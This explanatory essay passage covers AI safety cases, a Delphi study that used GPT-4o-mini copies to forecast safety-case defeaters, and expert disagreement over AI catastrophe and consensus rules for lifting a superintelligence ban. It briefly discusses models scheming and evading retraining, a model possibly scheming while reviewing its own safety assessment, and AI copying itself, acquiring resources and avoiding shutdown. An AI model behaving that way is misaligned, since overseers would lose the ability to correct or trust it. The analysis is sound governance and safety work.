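Anthropic's eight claims resemble a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something they can test or observe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of argument: that the system can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), and that the system wouldn't try to cause it (trustworthiness). METR mainly accepted an inability argument. A vote on whether a highly capable system's alignment is adequate would need one of the other two.

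Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how confident anyone should be in such a case. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers first build the argument, then look for "defeaters", meaning doubts that could undermine part of it, and finally decide whether the doubts that remain are acceptable. Some steps need a forecast, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable system within a day. For these, the researchers ran a Delphi study in which language models took the place of experts:

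1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received a description of the event and one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each gave a probability.
2. A program calculated the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the standard deviation was below ten percentage points, the process stopped.
3. Otherwise each copy saw a summary of the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds.
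4. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured copies whose answers had varied least between rounds.

The researchers tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The procedure's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, even though the forecasters had more recent information. The copies tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed more, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

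The team then asked about eight possible defeaters of a safety case on hacking. Seven got probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around attempts to retrain them, got 19 per cent. Repeating the process ten times gave similar figures, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

That consistency makes the process easy to repeat, but 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The weighting also favors copies that stick to their answers, even wrong ones, whereas Cooke's method favors experts who answer test questions accurately. Using a language model to estimate how likely language models are to scheme is also a problem, because the model could itself be scheming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught mistakes but can't count as an independent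 vote on whether Claude is trustworthy.

Confidence in a case also falls as the number of required parts grows. If a case has n independent parts that must all be true, and each has probability c, confidence in the whole is cⁿ. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment with seven parts, each part needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent. By the same formula, each part of a 50-part case would need about 99.9 per cent. Separate arguments for the same claim would help, because two independent arguments that each had an 80 per cent chance of being sound would give a 96 per cent chance that at least one was.

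Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues still think that producing the numbers improves a safety case by showing which doubts matter most, and they recommend that outsiders help look for doubts. A panel could likewise use the numbers to decide which parts of a developer's case to question before voting.

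### When discussion doesn't close the gap

A panel on alignment would need to include both people who fear catastrophe and people who find the idea far-fetched. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 such people together in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 concerned participants were specialists in AI or existential risk, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and on calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

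| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The researchers also found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to a leading crux to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

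The groups agreed about more than the table suggests. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important work by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over that period, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about how quickly things would go wrong and whether people would have time to respond. The researchers also suspected a deeper disagreement over how far to trust theoretical arguments about unprecedented events.

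The estimates are out of date, since they predate almost every system in use today, and 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't represent a field. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) is a journal version of the study, but it does not report a new round with the same people. The design would be worth repeating, because two months of motivated argument did not produce agreement and more Delphi rounds are unlikely to.

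### Do dissenters get a veto?

The argument for requiring consensus before lifting a ban on superintelligence is that lifting it may be irreversible. A government that waits too long can still lift the ban later, but if someone builds a system that escapes human control, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

Critics can reply that this gives a minority a veto. With a 95 per cent threshold, two members of a panel of 30 could block the change. Some dissenters may never be satisfied. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. At the other end of the debate, the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The outcome could again depend on how many seats each side gets.

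The veto is easier to defend when the dissenters see a large risk. Suppose 19 members put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent and 11 put it at 20 per cent. The average is 7.4 per cent, so a government using the 1 per cent cut-off would keep the restriction based on the average alone. If the 11 said 2 per cent instead, the average would be 0.8 per cent and the same government would lift the restriction, but the two-thirds rule would still let the 11 block the change. The critics then have a point, unless the government has some reason to trust the dissenters more than the majority.

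A partial remedy is to have members who oppose lifting the restriction state their cruxes before the vote, meaning the evidence that would change their minds. The developer could then try to provide it. This would expose anyone who kept changing what evidence they required. It wouldn't help with someone who honestly believes that no test on a weaker system can show that a stronger one is safe, as MIRI's treaty drafters come close to arguing. If that belief is correct, the lack of consensus is a good reason to keep the restriction.

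The consensus could also be wrong, and a high threshold offers little protection if most members relied on the same company's tests. For an irreversible step, the law should also require evidence from evaluators with full access to the developer's records.

The opposite worry is that agreement will come too late. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to emphasise that several basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He therefore wants governments to act despite the uncertainty and pause AI development now.

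If Irving is right, a tightening trigger that waits for experts to agree on the danger could fail completely. A loosening trigger would fail more safely, because lasting disagreement would keep an existing ban in place. But if researchers could settle the dispute only by building the banned system, experts might never agree that it was safe, and a ban "until there is consensus" would last until a legislature ended it without consensus.
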